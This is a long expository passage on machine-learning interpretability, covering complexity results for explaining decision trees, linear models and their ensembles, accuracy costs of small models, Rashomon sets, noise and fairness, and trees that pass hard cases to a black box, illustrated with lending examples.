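- A #P-complete problem asks how many solutions there are. A #P-hard problem is at least as difficult.

Neither single trees nor single linear models are easier to explain for every type of question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is fast for a linear model, because a program can rank the features by how much each contributes. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a missed payment, 4 for high debt, 2 for a new account and 1 for unverified income, and refuses anyone with at least 6. If an applicant has all four, the missed payment alone does not guarantee a refusal, but the missed payment and high debt add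 up to 9 points, so those two features are a smallest sufficient reason. In a tree, a feature can matter on some paths and not on others, so no such ranking works, and Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for trees.

Counting is easier for a tree than for a linear model. To find how many kinds of applicant a tree refuses, a program adds up the cases at each refusal leaf, which gives 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 of the 16 kinds for the original loan tree. For a linear model, the program has to count the combinations of weights that reach the cut-off, which is #P-complete. The difficulty comes from weights with many digits. Barceló and colleagues showed that exact counting is also fast when the weights are small whole numbers, as on a scorecard, and that a close approximation is fast for any linear model.

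Deep networks did worse than trees on every question the researchers compared. On the question of the smallest change, they also found that networks with six layers are easier to explain than networks with 36, given a limit on the precision of the weights and an unproven assumption about circuits built from majority votes.

### Five questions about an ensemble

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, applied this method to ensembles. Their proofs cover plain majority votes, as in a random forest, and weighted votes, as in boosting. For an applicant whom a lender has refused, their five questions are:

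1. Do these particular features, such as a missed payment and high debt, guarantee the refusal whatever the others are?
2. What is the smallest number of features that would have to change for an approval?
3. What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the refusal?
4. If these features stay fixed and the others vary freely, what share of the possible applicants would the lender refuse?
5. What is the SHAP value of a given feature, assuming that the features are independent?

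| Question | One tree | Vote among trees | One linear model | Vote among linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check a set | Fast | coNP-complete | Fast | coNP-complete |
| 2. Smallest change | Fast | NP-complete | Fast | NP-complete |
| 3. Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| 4. Share of cases | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| 5. SHAP value | Fast | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

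All five questions are harder to answer for a vote among trees than for one tree. With linear models, a vote makes the first three harder, while the other two are already hard for one model. If the weights are small whole numbers, questions 4 and 5 also become fast to answer for one linear model, but not for a vote among many.

An ensemble of networks is no harder to explain than one network by this measure, because a program can quickly merge the networks into a single larger one with a final layer that adds up the votes. A tree has no compact way to add up votes, as the lender's 21 signs show.

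The result for SHAP is compatible with TreeExplainer, which calculates exact values quickly for ensembles of thousands of trees, because the two concern different outputs. A program that explains the total score can handle the trees one by one, since the SHAP values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree. Bassan and colleagues study the final yes or no, after the cut-off, where the values can no longer be calculated tree by tree. SHAP values for the final decision add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, so a program could use them to work out how many cases get a yes. Calculating the values is therefore at least as hard as counting those cases.

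### Why small members do not help

A designer might hope to keep an ensemble interpretable by making every tree tiny. Bassan and colleagues proved that this does not work in general, and their proof starts from an ordinary rule set. Take a lender with 100 refusal rules, each with at most three conditions, who approves everyone else. The same policy can be built as a vote in two steps:

1. Turn each rule into a small tree that votes to refuse if the rule applies and to approve otherwise. A rule with three conditions needs only four leaves.
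2. Add 99 trees that always vote to refuse.

If even one rule applies, at least 100 of the 199 trees vote to refuse, so the lender refuses. If no rule applies, only 99 do, and the lender approves. Deciding whether this ensemble ever approves anyone is therefore the same satisfiability problem that makes rule lists hard to explain, and it is NP-complete even when every rule has three conditions. Finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision is hard even when each tree uses only two features.

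For the first three questions, this result does not apply to trees that each make a single yes-or-no test, because a vote among them is a linear model. In the example with 21 signs, an applicant with 14 of them needs to remove four to get a loan, and any 11 of the 14 are a smallest sufficient reason. Counting is also simple when the votes have equal weight. If eight signs are present and the other 13 vary freely, only 1 + 13 + 78 = 92 of the 8,192 combinations have fewer than the three further signs needed for a refusal, so the lender refuses 98.9% of them. The difficulty therefore arises when the models in the vote each combine features.

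### Two linear models and a handful of trees

Reducing the number of members affects linear models and trees very differently. Two linear models are enough to make questions 1 and 2 hard. Suppose, for example, that an application form lists five possible debts of $12,000, $17,000, $23,000, $31,000 and $38,000. One linear model votes to approve if the applicant's debts total less than $60,000, and the other if they total more. A tie counts as an approval, so the lender refuses only people who owe exactly $60,000.

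Each model is trivial to read, but finding out whether the pair ever refuses anyone means looking for debts that add up to exactly the target. With a target of $60,000, the pair refuses an applicant whose debts are $12,000, $17,000 and $31,000. With a target of $62,000, no combination works, and the lender approves everyone. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete when there is no limit on the number or size of the amounts.

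Bassan and colleagues say in their summary that two linear models are enough in every setting they examined, but their proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete uses five. Subset sum also becomes easy when the numbers are small. For two scorecards whose totals run from 0 to 17, a program needs to track at most 18 × 18 = 324 pairs of totals, and it can answer questions 1, 2 and 4 from those. The hardness result is therefore a weak argument against combining two ordinary scorecards.

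For trees, questions 1, 2, 4 and 5 from the list are manageable if the number of trees is small and fixed. Every applicant reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so a program can go through all the ways of choosing one leaf per tree. It discards any choice whose paths contradict each other, such as when one path requires high debt and another requires low debt. Each remaining choice describes a separate group of applicants who all get the same votes. These groups partition the applicants as the leaves of one large tree would, and the program can use them to answer the four questions.

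Three trees with 20 leaves each give at most 20³ = 8,000 combinations of leaves. The 500 boosted trees in the study by Liu and colleagues have 64 leaves each, so they give up to 64⁵⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 904 digits. The method is therefore practical for a few trees but not for a typical forest.

Question 3 is NP-complete even for one tree, so limiting the number of trees does not make it fast to answer. With only a few trees, a program can still quickly find a sufficient reason, as it can for a single tree, but that reason may not be the shortest.

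Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones for limiting the computer's work. With 192 leaves in total, three trees of 64 leaves give 262,144 combinations of one leaf from each tree, while 64 trees of three leaves give about 3 × 10³⁰. But the findings of Piltaver and colleagues favour shallow trees for people who follow the paths by hand.

### Which results depend on unproven assumptions

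Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, so "hard" here means hard if certain widely held beliefs are true. The results do not all need the same belief:

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of trees is manageable for questions 1, 2, 4 and 5 | None |
| A vote among trees has no fast method for questions 1, 2, 4 and 5, though one tree does | P ≠ NP |
| Two linear models have no fast method for questions 1 and 2 | P ≠ NP |
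| The smallest sufficient reason is harder for a vote among trees than for one tree | NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ |
| For trees of unlimited size, the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of trees | FPT ≠ W[1] |

The last row concerns how fast the work grows. If each of k trees has m leaves, trying every choice of one leaf per tree takes about mᵏ steps, so each extra tree multiplies the work by m. Problems in the class FPT avoid this. Their running time may rise steeply with k, but the exponent on the size of the model stays the same. W[1] is a larger class that includes the problem of finding a clique, a set of k points in a network that are all connected to each other. Question 1 is closely related. Its points are the leaves that vote for the opposite prediction, and two leaves from different trees are connected if their paths do not conflict. A large enough clique is a set of votes that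 would overturn the prediction.

Bottesch (2018), in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, sets out how the assumptions are related:

Exponential Time Hypothesis ⇒ FPT ≠ W[1] ⇒ P ≠ NP

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the version of Boolean satisfiability in which each constraint has at most three variables. It held that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes at most about

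2^(c · n · log log n / √log n)

steps for n variables, where c is a constant, apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, but the total is still far from polynomial. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis, with an algorithm that counts the solutions as well.

The refutation removes the main support for FPT ≠ W[1] without disproving it. Before October, a researcher could argue that if the two classes were equal, 3-SAT would have an algorithm faster than exponential, which seemed very unlikely. Such an algorithm now exists, so that argument no longer works. The remaining support is the intuition that no general shortcut replaces a search through many possible solutions. FPT ≠ W[1] was already less secure than P ≠ NP, because Bottesch gave evidence that it would be considerably harder to prove.

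For ensembles, only the last row of the table depends on FPT ≠ W[1]. If that assumption were false, checking a sufficient set would scale better with the number of trees than Bassan and colleagues expect, which would strengthen the case for small tree ensembles. The results that rely on P ≠ NP are unaffected. The new algorithm may help with rules of at most three conditions, whose constraints have the form it can handle. But as Computational Complexity points out, it gives nothing new for subset sum, the problem behind the result on two linear models. The best method for subset sum still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 debts.

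### Worst cases and human readers

A critic can object that these results are about computers rather than people. Running time is measured relative to the model's size, so the tree with 705,432 leaves belongs to an "interpretable" class because a program could find the smallest change for an applicant by going through the leaves once, even though nobody could read the tree. Simulation is also fast for every model discussed here, including a forest or a deep network, so the theory does not capture the difficulty people had working through a network by hand.

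The proofs also concern the worst case. A hard problem can have many easy instances, and SAT solvers have handled long rule lists well in practice. Bassan and colleagues cite similar methods that translate tree ensembles into logical constraints and pass them to a solver. Barceló and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They do not claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability, and they note that the ranking of models depends on the questions chosen.

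A person, like a computer, needs a procedure to answer a question about a model. A reader who wants to know what would reverse a tree's decision can look at each leaf with the opposite prediction and count the answers that would have to change. If P ≠ NP, no comparable procedure stays manageable for every vote among trees. This is a reason to doubt that people can reliably answer such questions about large ensembles by inspecting them. A program can read 705,432 leaves and a person cannot, so the fact that a question is easy to compute is much weaker evidence that people understand the model.

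The theory also provides little information about very small ensembles. Three trees with four leaves each have at most 64 combinations of leaves, which a patient reader could check. An experiment could give one group these three trees and another group a single tree that makes the same predictions, then ask both for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. If the first group did as well as the second, the preference for a single model would need to become a limit on the number of models that vote, rather than a rule against voting.

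### Turning an ensemble into one tree or a few rules

A designer can try to replace a hard-to-explain vote with a born-again tree, which is a single tree built to reproduce an ensemble's predictions. An exact copy loses no accuracy, but it can be very large. In the example with 21 signs, even the smallest exact tree has this problem, so no algorithm can avoid it.

A smaller tree has to disagree with the ensemble in some cases. If all combinations of signs are equally common, a six-leaf tree that takes the majority of only three of the 21 signs agrees with the full vote 63% of the time. A tree that takes the majority of five signs has 20 leaves and agrees 67% of the time. Real warning signs tend to occur together, so a few of them would predict the rest better, and a small tree would probably disagree with the full vote less often.

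Liu and colleagues extract rules instead. Every point in every tree of the ensemble gives a possible rule, made up of the answers that lead from the top of the tree to that point. Their method chooses a limited number of these rules and gives each one a weight, so as to minimise

squared error of the weighted sum of rules + penalty for large weights

If the method selects a point in a tree, it cannot select any point below it. It can therefore end a rule after one condition or keep more conditions where they improve the predictions. Earlier methods such as RuleFit could select rules but not shorten them, while ForestPrune could shorten whole trees but not select single rules. A designer can limit the number of rules, their total number of conditions, or the number of different features in each rule, added up across the rules. This makes model size and sparsity, two of the usual criteria,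 part of the extraction.

In the household income example, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in income that a model accounts for on new data:

| Model | Rules to read | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 4 | 0.28 |
| Rules extracted from the ensemble | 10 | 0.50 |
| 500 boosted trees | 32,000 | 0.55 |

Ten rules keep about nine-tenths of the ensemble's R². On another dataset, about wind, accuracy rose sharply with up to 16 rules and barely improved after that. The comparison with the single tree is less informative because that tree has only four leaves, and a larger one might have done better.

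Several of the extracted rules can apply to the same household, whereas only one leaf of a tree can. The reader has to add up the rules' weights, so the result is still a small ensemble. But ten rules can apply in at most 1,024 combinations, which a program can check almost instantly.

If the ten rules replace the ensemble, the remaining error doesn't matter for the explanation, because the rules are now the model. The error does matter if a lender keeps using the ensemble for its decisions and gives applicants the rules as reasons. Rudin's objection to post-hoc imitations then applies to the rules.

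## What a small model costs in accuracy and in what it hides

Liu and colleagues extracted ten rules that kept about nine-tenths of their ensemble's R². Researchers disagree about how typical such a loss is. Rudin tells developers not to assume that interpretability reduces accuracy, while Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and single trees a B. A small model can also leave out features and groups that matter, and accuracy scores don't show readers what is missing.

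### Comparisons on tables of data

The INSEAD Knowledge article *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, about a study with Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp, reports that a readable model could replace a black box without any loss of accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets. But in the study itself, the best black box beat the best readable model on 68.89% of the 90 datasets. The two percentages are so close that the article has probably reversed the finding, though it may be counting small losses as no loss.

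The study limited readable models to seven leaves, rules or weights. Its black boxes were random forests, support vector machines, networks with one hidden layer, and trees, rules and linear models with more than 50 parts. The readable models were usually less accurate, but usually not by much. On a few datasets the gap was very large, and on a few others the readable model was clearly better, so a lender would have to try both kinds to find out which case applied. Training the small model on the black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes improved it slightly on average.

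How far a readable model falls behind a black box can depend on how accuracy is measured. In the housing data from Bell and colleagues' experiment on people, the best black box classified 89% of houses correctly and the best readable model 88%. But tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they needed a model whose top-ranked quarter contained as many houses as possible that were really worth $645,000 or more. The share was 0.85 for boosted trees and 0.78 for the decision tree, the best readable model on this measure. Across some 21,600 houses, boosted trees would therefore put about 380 more of these houses among the 5,400 inspected. The random forest that Bell and colleagues showed to participants also scored 0.78, so the gap depends on which black box is used for comparison.

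In the school data, the best readable model, a logistic regression, matched the best black box at 0.77. The decision tree scored only 0.58, so a school that insisted on if-then rules would have sent many more tutors to pupils who did not need them. Claims that "interpretable models" match black boxes often group trees with linear models, even though the trees may score lower.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting categories, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little guidance on which to choose. For predicting quantities, the methods that performed best were additive models, which learn a curve for each feature, and formulas found by automated search. Methods that search for the sparsest model took much longer to train. The benchmark compares readable models only with each other, so it doesn't measure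 how much accuracy is lost by using one instead of a black box.

These comparisons also don't include the newest networks for tabular data. If these networks now predict better than boosted trees, as Prior Labs claims, the accuracy gap may have widened since Bell's 2022 study.

A seven-leaf decision tree over raw pixels or words cannot recognise a face or write a paragraph. According to INSEAD Knowledge's article, which otherwise favours simple models, a black box may be the only feasible option for such image and language tasks.

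### Why a good simple model may exist

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer an explanation for the many datasets on which simple models do well. It starts from the Rashomon set, which contains every model f of a given kind that satisfies

error of f ≤ lowest error + θ

where both errors are measured on the training data and θ is a tolerance. If the best model is wrong about 10% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong about 11% or fewer. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of all models of that kind.

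The basic argument is probabilistic. Suppose 1% of all complex models are in the Rashomon set, and the simple models are scattered among the complex ones as if drawn at random. The chance that a given simple model is outside the set is 0.99, and the chance that 459 of them all are is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%. A class of a few hundred simple models would then almost certainly include a good one, even if nobody has found it yet.

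Simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge. A second version of the argument drops that assumption but needs three conditions:

1. Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, meaning that the two give similar outputs.
2. The measure of error is smooth, so that models with similar outputs have similar errors.
3. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models, not just isolated ones.

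Each separate neighbourhood then contains at least one simple, accurate model. A larger set has room for more neighbourhoods, so it contains more simple models.

The first condition does most of the work, and for small trees it is the point in dispute. Semenova and colleagues cite results from approximation theory on functions that are constant within each part of a partition, as trees are. For one broad class of smooth functions, the guaranteed error falls in proportion to

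N^(−1/d)

where N is the number of parts and d the number of features. Halving the guaranteed error takes 2ᵈ times as many parts. With ten features, a tree would need 1,024 times as many leaves. Real data may be much kinder than this guarantee, but the theory alone doesn't promise a tree that anyone could read. Semenova and colleagues say that most of the conditions are hard to check in practice.

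Their experimental results are more useful. They compared logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 datasets, and estimated the Rashomon ratio for each dataset by sampling decision trees of depth seven. On datasets with larger ratios, all five methods had accuracies within about five percentage points of each other, and all were nearly as accurate on new cases as in training.

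Even the larger ratios were only about 10⁻³⁹ or 10⁻⁴⁰. Most of the trees counted probably make absurd predictions, since the leaves of a 128-leaf tree can be labeled in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways. The ratio can therefore be used to rank datasets, but it is not the probability of finding a good small tree.

Semenova and colleagues draw a practical test from this. A lender can quickly run several standard methods and, if they all perform about equally well, look for a small model. When the researchers made trees deeper or formulas more complicated, the lowest error on all 52 datasets fell at first while the ratio held steady or grew. After that, the error barely improved and the ratio shrank. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

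A good simple model does not always exist. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that most real tabular datasets show a large Rashomon effect, meaning that many different models perform about equally well, but adds that it is easy to construct cases where the set of good models is extremely small. Small decision trees also imitate some policies badly, such as a vote among 21 warning signs.

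### How noise helps simple models

Data about people are noisy. Whether someone is arrested within two years of leaving prison depends partly on luck, such as whether they find a job, and clerks also record some outcomes wrongly. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise leads to simpler models in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable from one sample of data to another.
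2. The gap between performance in training and on new cases therefore grows.
3. Analysts notice the gap when they test on held-back data, and switch to a simpler kind of model.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler kind, so an even simpler one may do as well.

Suppose a network is wrong about 10% of borrowers and a small tree about 15%. Flipping a random 20% of the recorded outcomes raises the network's measured error to 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of the network's errors, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The tree's measured error rises to 29%, so its disadvantage shrinks from five points to three. With a tolerance of four points, the flips move the tree into the Rashomon set.

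If the flips are clerical mistakes, the network is still five points better at predicting who really repaid, and a lender who chose the tree would lose money. If the outcomes depend on luck, three points is the most the network could gain. The accuracy scores are the same in both cases, but the smaller gap is a reason to favor the tree only in the second.

For the third step, the researchers added noise to four real datasets and used held-back data to choose the depth of a CART tree. The chosen depth fell as the noise increased. For the fourth, they found larger Rashomon ratios among simpler models on 19 datasets, and proved the same for trees under certain assumptions. The ratio is larger for shallower trees because each extra level of depth adds far more bad trees than good ones. But "good" here means only close to the best model in the same class. Whether that best model is close to the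 best black box is a separate question, which the researchers settled by testing in the third step.

### Equally good trees that use different features

A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find a small tree, but harder to learn anything about borrowers from the one that was found. Suppose a lender has these records:

| Borrowers | Number | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| High debt and a new account | 100 | 90 |
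| High debt only | 50 | 25 |
| New account only | 50 | 25 |
| Neither | 800 | 20 |

One tree has a single question and rejects everyone with high debt. It rejects 35 people who would have repaid and approves 45 who default, making 80 errors in 1,000. Another tree rejects everyone with a new account and also makes 80 errors. The two trees are equally small and accurate, but they share no features and classify 100 borrowers differently. A reader would conclude from the first tree that debt is what matters, and from the second that account age is.

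Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, cite a limit on how far such models can disagree. Two yes-or-no models can differ only on cases where one of them is wrong, so if the best model has error e and the other is within ε of it, they disagree on at most a share

2e + ε

of the cases. For the two trees here, that allows up to 160 borrowers. If the best model is wrong about 25% of cases, an almost equally accurate one could disagree with it on half of them. Noise raises e, so the same noise that makes a simple model competitive also leaves more room for disagreement. Semenova and colleagues found in their study of noise that the good models do tend to differ more in their predictions as noise increases.

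The choice between the two trees is also unstable. If one borrower with high debt and an old account had repaid instead of defaulting, the debt tree would make 81 errors and the account tree 79. If one more such borrower had defaulted, the debt tree would make 79 errors and the account tree 81. One record in 1,000 therefore determines which feature appears in the tree and what happens to 100 applicants. A better algorithm would not prevent this, because GOSDT would correctly return whichever tree had the lower score.

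In a larger tree, a different first question changes every group below it. This is how Breiman could get a quite different tree by removing a few cases. A forest averages over many such trees, so its predictions change much less.

The lender used the debt tree, so debt was the reason for the refusal, and that explanation is true despite the instability. But the instability weakens the lender's answer if the applicant asks why that tree was used and not the other, under which the same person might have been approved.

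### What sparsity leaves out

In the same records, a tree that uses both features still makes 80 errors, because borrowers with only one of the two signs default exactly half the time. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the one-question tree scores 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, and any tree with a third leaf scores at least 0.11. The search therefore drops one of the features. But among borrowers with high debt, 90% of those with new accounts default, compared with 50% of the rest. The tree that uses only debt doesn't show this difference, and its accuracy doesn't indicate that anything is missing.

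A feature missing from a sparse tree may still be relevant, because it may be closely related to a feature the tree does use. In Breiman's hepatitis data, for example, either of two features could replace the other. The omission doesn't matter to someone who reads the tree only to predict its output, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to learn about borrowers, or an auditor who takes the absence of a sensitive feature as proof that the tree treats everyone alike.

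Small groups can also disappear from the model. With 1,000 loans and a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, every leaf of the best tree must hold at least ten borrowers. Deleting a smaller leaf and sending its borrowers down the neighbouring branch would add at most nine errors, or 0.009, and would save 0.01. If a group takes two extra leaves to single out, doing so must prevent more than 20 errors. Suppose nine borrowers with an unusual kind of income all repay, and the rest of their branch defaults. The best tree refuses all nine, which adds only 0.009 to the overall error even though the tree is wrong about everyone in the group.

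Langlade and colleagues searched for the fairest and least fair models within a chosen margin of the best accuracy and below a chosen size. They did this for scorecards and for decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can rejoin. Models within 1% of the best training accuracy ranged from strongly favouring a protected group to strongly disfavouring it. A tight size limit narrowed this range and in some cases hurt particular groups more than others. A lender who insists on a very small model may therefore rule out a fairer one that is just as accurate.

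In one of their examples, a scorecard for credit card customers gives five points for each of two late payments and two points for being female, and predicts default if the total is above ten. A man with both late payments and no other points scores ten and is not predicted to default, but a woman with the same record scores twelve and is. Anyone who reads the card can see this, but the same rule might have gone unnoticed inside a forest of decision trees.

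Training many near-best trees and looking at several partly remedies the omissions, as doctors can do with the falling trees that Babbar and colleagues designed. The reader then sees that debt and account age are interchangeable. But having to read several trees removes part of the appeal of a small model, which was that there was only one to read.

### When a small tree can approximate a policy

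Whether a small tree exists also depends on which questions it may contain. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, take a fixed yes-or-no policy, which could be a neural network, and a set of simple questions. They measure a tree by its depth and want it to agree with the policy on nearly all cases, whatever mix of cases arrives. They proved that there are only three possibilities, which a policy of refusing anyone whose debt exceeds their income can illustrate:

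1. **No tree comes close.** If the questions concern only debt, a tree cannot separate two applicants with the same debt and different incomes. For some mixes of applicants, it will be wrong often, however deep it is.
2. **Some tree always comes close, but no depth is enough for every mix.** If the questions compare debt and income separately with thresholds, a tree can approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. The more closely the applicants crowd around the boundary, the finer the steps have to be.
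3. **One fixed depth is enough for every mix and every level of accuracy.** If "debt minus income" is a feature, a single question is enough.

Bressan and colleagues proved that there are no cases in between, such as policies for which the depth grows slowly as the required accuracy rises, when the set of questions has a bounded VC dimension (a limit on how many ways the questions can divide a set of cases). If depth can be limited by the required accuracy alone, then some constant depth works for all accuracies.

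A gap between the two kinds of case can move a policy from the second possibility to the third. Bressan and colleagues use the example of a ball with an empty margin around its boundary. In lending, suppose that incomes run up to $100,000 and nobody's debt is within $1,000 of their income. A tree can sort applicants into 50 income bands of $2,000 each with at most six questions, then compare each applicant's debt with the middle of their band. This classifies every applicant correctly with at most seven questions.

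That tree has 100 leaves, however. A path of seven questions is easy to follow, but few people could take in the whole tree, so a tree that is "interpretable" in the theorem's sense can still be unreadable. The constant might also be 7,000 instead of seven. Bressan and colleagues prove that such trees exist but leave open how to find them and how much data that would take. They also require one depth to suit every possible mix of cases, while a lender has to deal only with the people who actually apply. The theorem is most useful as a warning that searching for a better tree will not help if its questions use the wrong features.

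### Trees that pass some cases to a black box

A designer who finds that a small tree is too inaccurate does not have to give it up for every case. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, train trees in which each leaf either makes a prediction or passes its cases to a black box. The share of cases that the tree predicts itself is its coverage. Training looks for the lowest value of

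error + p × share of cases passed on + price of the leaves

where p is the price of passing on a case. Suppose a leaf holds 100 borrowers, and its own prediction is wrong about 20 of them while the black box is wrong about eight. Passing them on lowers the error by 0.12 per borrower, so the leaf does so if p is below 0.12.

On a dataset of 4,601 emails, where the task was to detect spam, the results were:

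| Share predicted by the tree | Accuracy of the combined system |
|---|---|
| None (black box alone) | 94.7% |
| 30.5% | 93.6% |
| 53.7% | 90.9% |
| 79.8% | 83.0% |

The tree can take over almost a third of the emails with a loss of about one percentage point in accuracy, but accuracy falls much more steeply over the last quarter or so of the coverage. Part of the drop comes from the set-up, because the trees were given only whether each number was above or below its median, while the black box had the original values. In another test with the original values, the combined systems averaged about 94% accuracy over the levels of coverage tested. Schwartz and colleagues tuned the trees in that test for accuracy, so those trees may have been larger.

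The accuracy gap was smaller on FICO's credit data. The black box classified 73.0% of applicants correctly, and a tree that predicted every case classified 69.6% correctly. When a tree predicted 82.4% of the cases and passed the rest to the black box, the combined accuracy was 71.7%.

On average over 15 datasets, accuracy fell only from about 85.4% to 83.9% as the minimum coverage rose from a quarter to three-quarters. That average can be misleading, because accuracy can be high even when a model misses every rare case. For thyroid disease, the tree predicted every case and scored 93.9%, better than the black box's 92.6%. But only 6.1% of the patients were ill, so a perfectly interpretable tree could also score 93.9% by calling everyone healthy, without finding any of the sick patients.

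Schwartz and colleagues tried three ways to build the trees. The simplest trains an ordinary CART tree and then decides which leaves should pass on their cases. The other two take the black box into account while choosing the questions, one of them by exact search. On the 15 datasets, their average scores were within 0.6 points of each other. A proof helps to explain why. If the black box is equally accurate in every group and CART has found the best ordinary tree, with error R, the simple method's error exceeds the best possible by at most

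R × (1 − 2R)

at any level of coverage, apart from small errors in choosing which leaves to pass on. This is largest at R = 0.25, where it is 12.5 percentage points. At R = 0.05 it is 4.5. The guarantee fails if the black box is much better in some groups than in others, and on artificial data with that property the two more elaborate methods did win.

The same approach works for images once a network has turned them into named concepts. On photographs of 200 bird species, a tree of depth eight used 112 concepts, such as bill colour, and passed the hard cases to a network that works directly on the pixels. With the tree classifying 57% of the photographs, the system matched the accuracy of a concept model whose second stage was a network with about 60,000 parameters. One path through the tree identified a green kingfisher. A belted kingfisher followed the same path for the first four questions,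 but because its back was grey, the tree passed it to the pixel network, which identified it correctly.

When the tree makes the prediction, its path guarantees the result, as in any tree. In the bird example, though, the path depends on concepts scored by a network, which may have got them wrong. When the tree passes a case to the black box, the path explains only why the black box was used. If a lender adopted such a system, the applicants whose cases were hardest to decide would be the most likely to get no readable reason, and some of them would have the most cause to ask for one.
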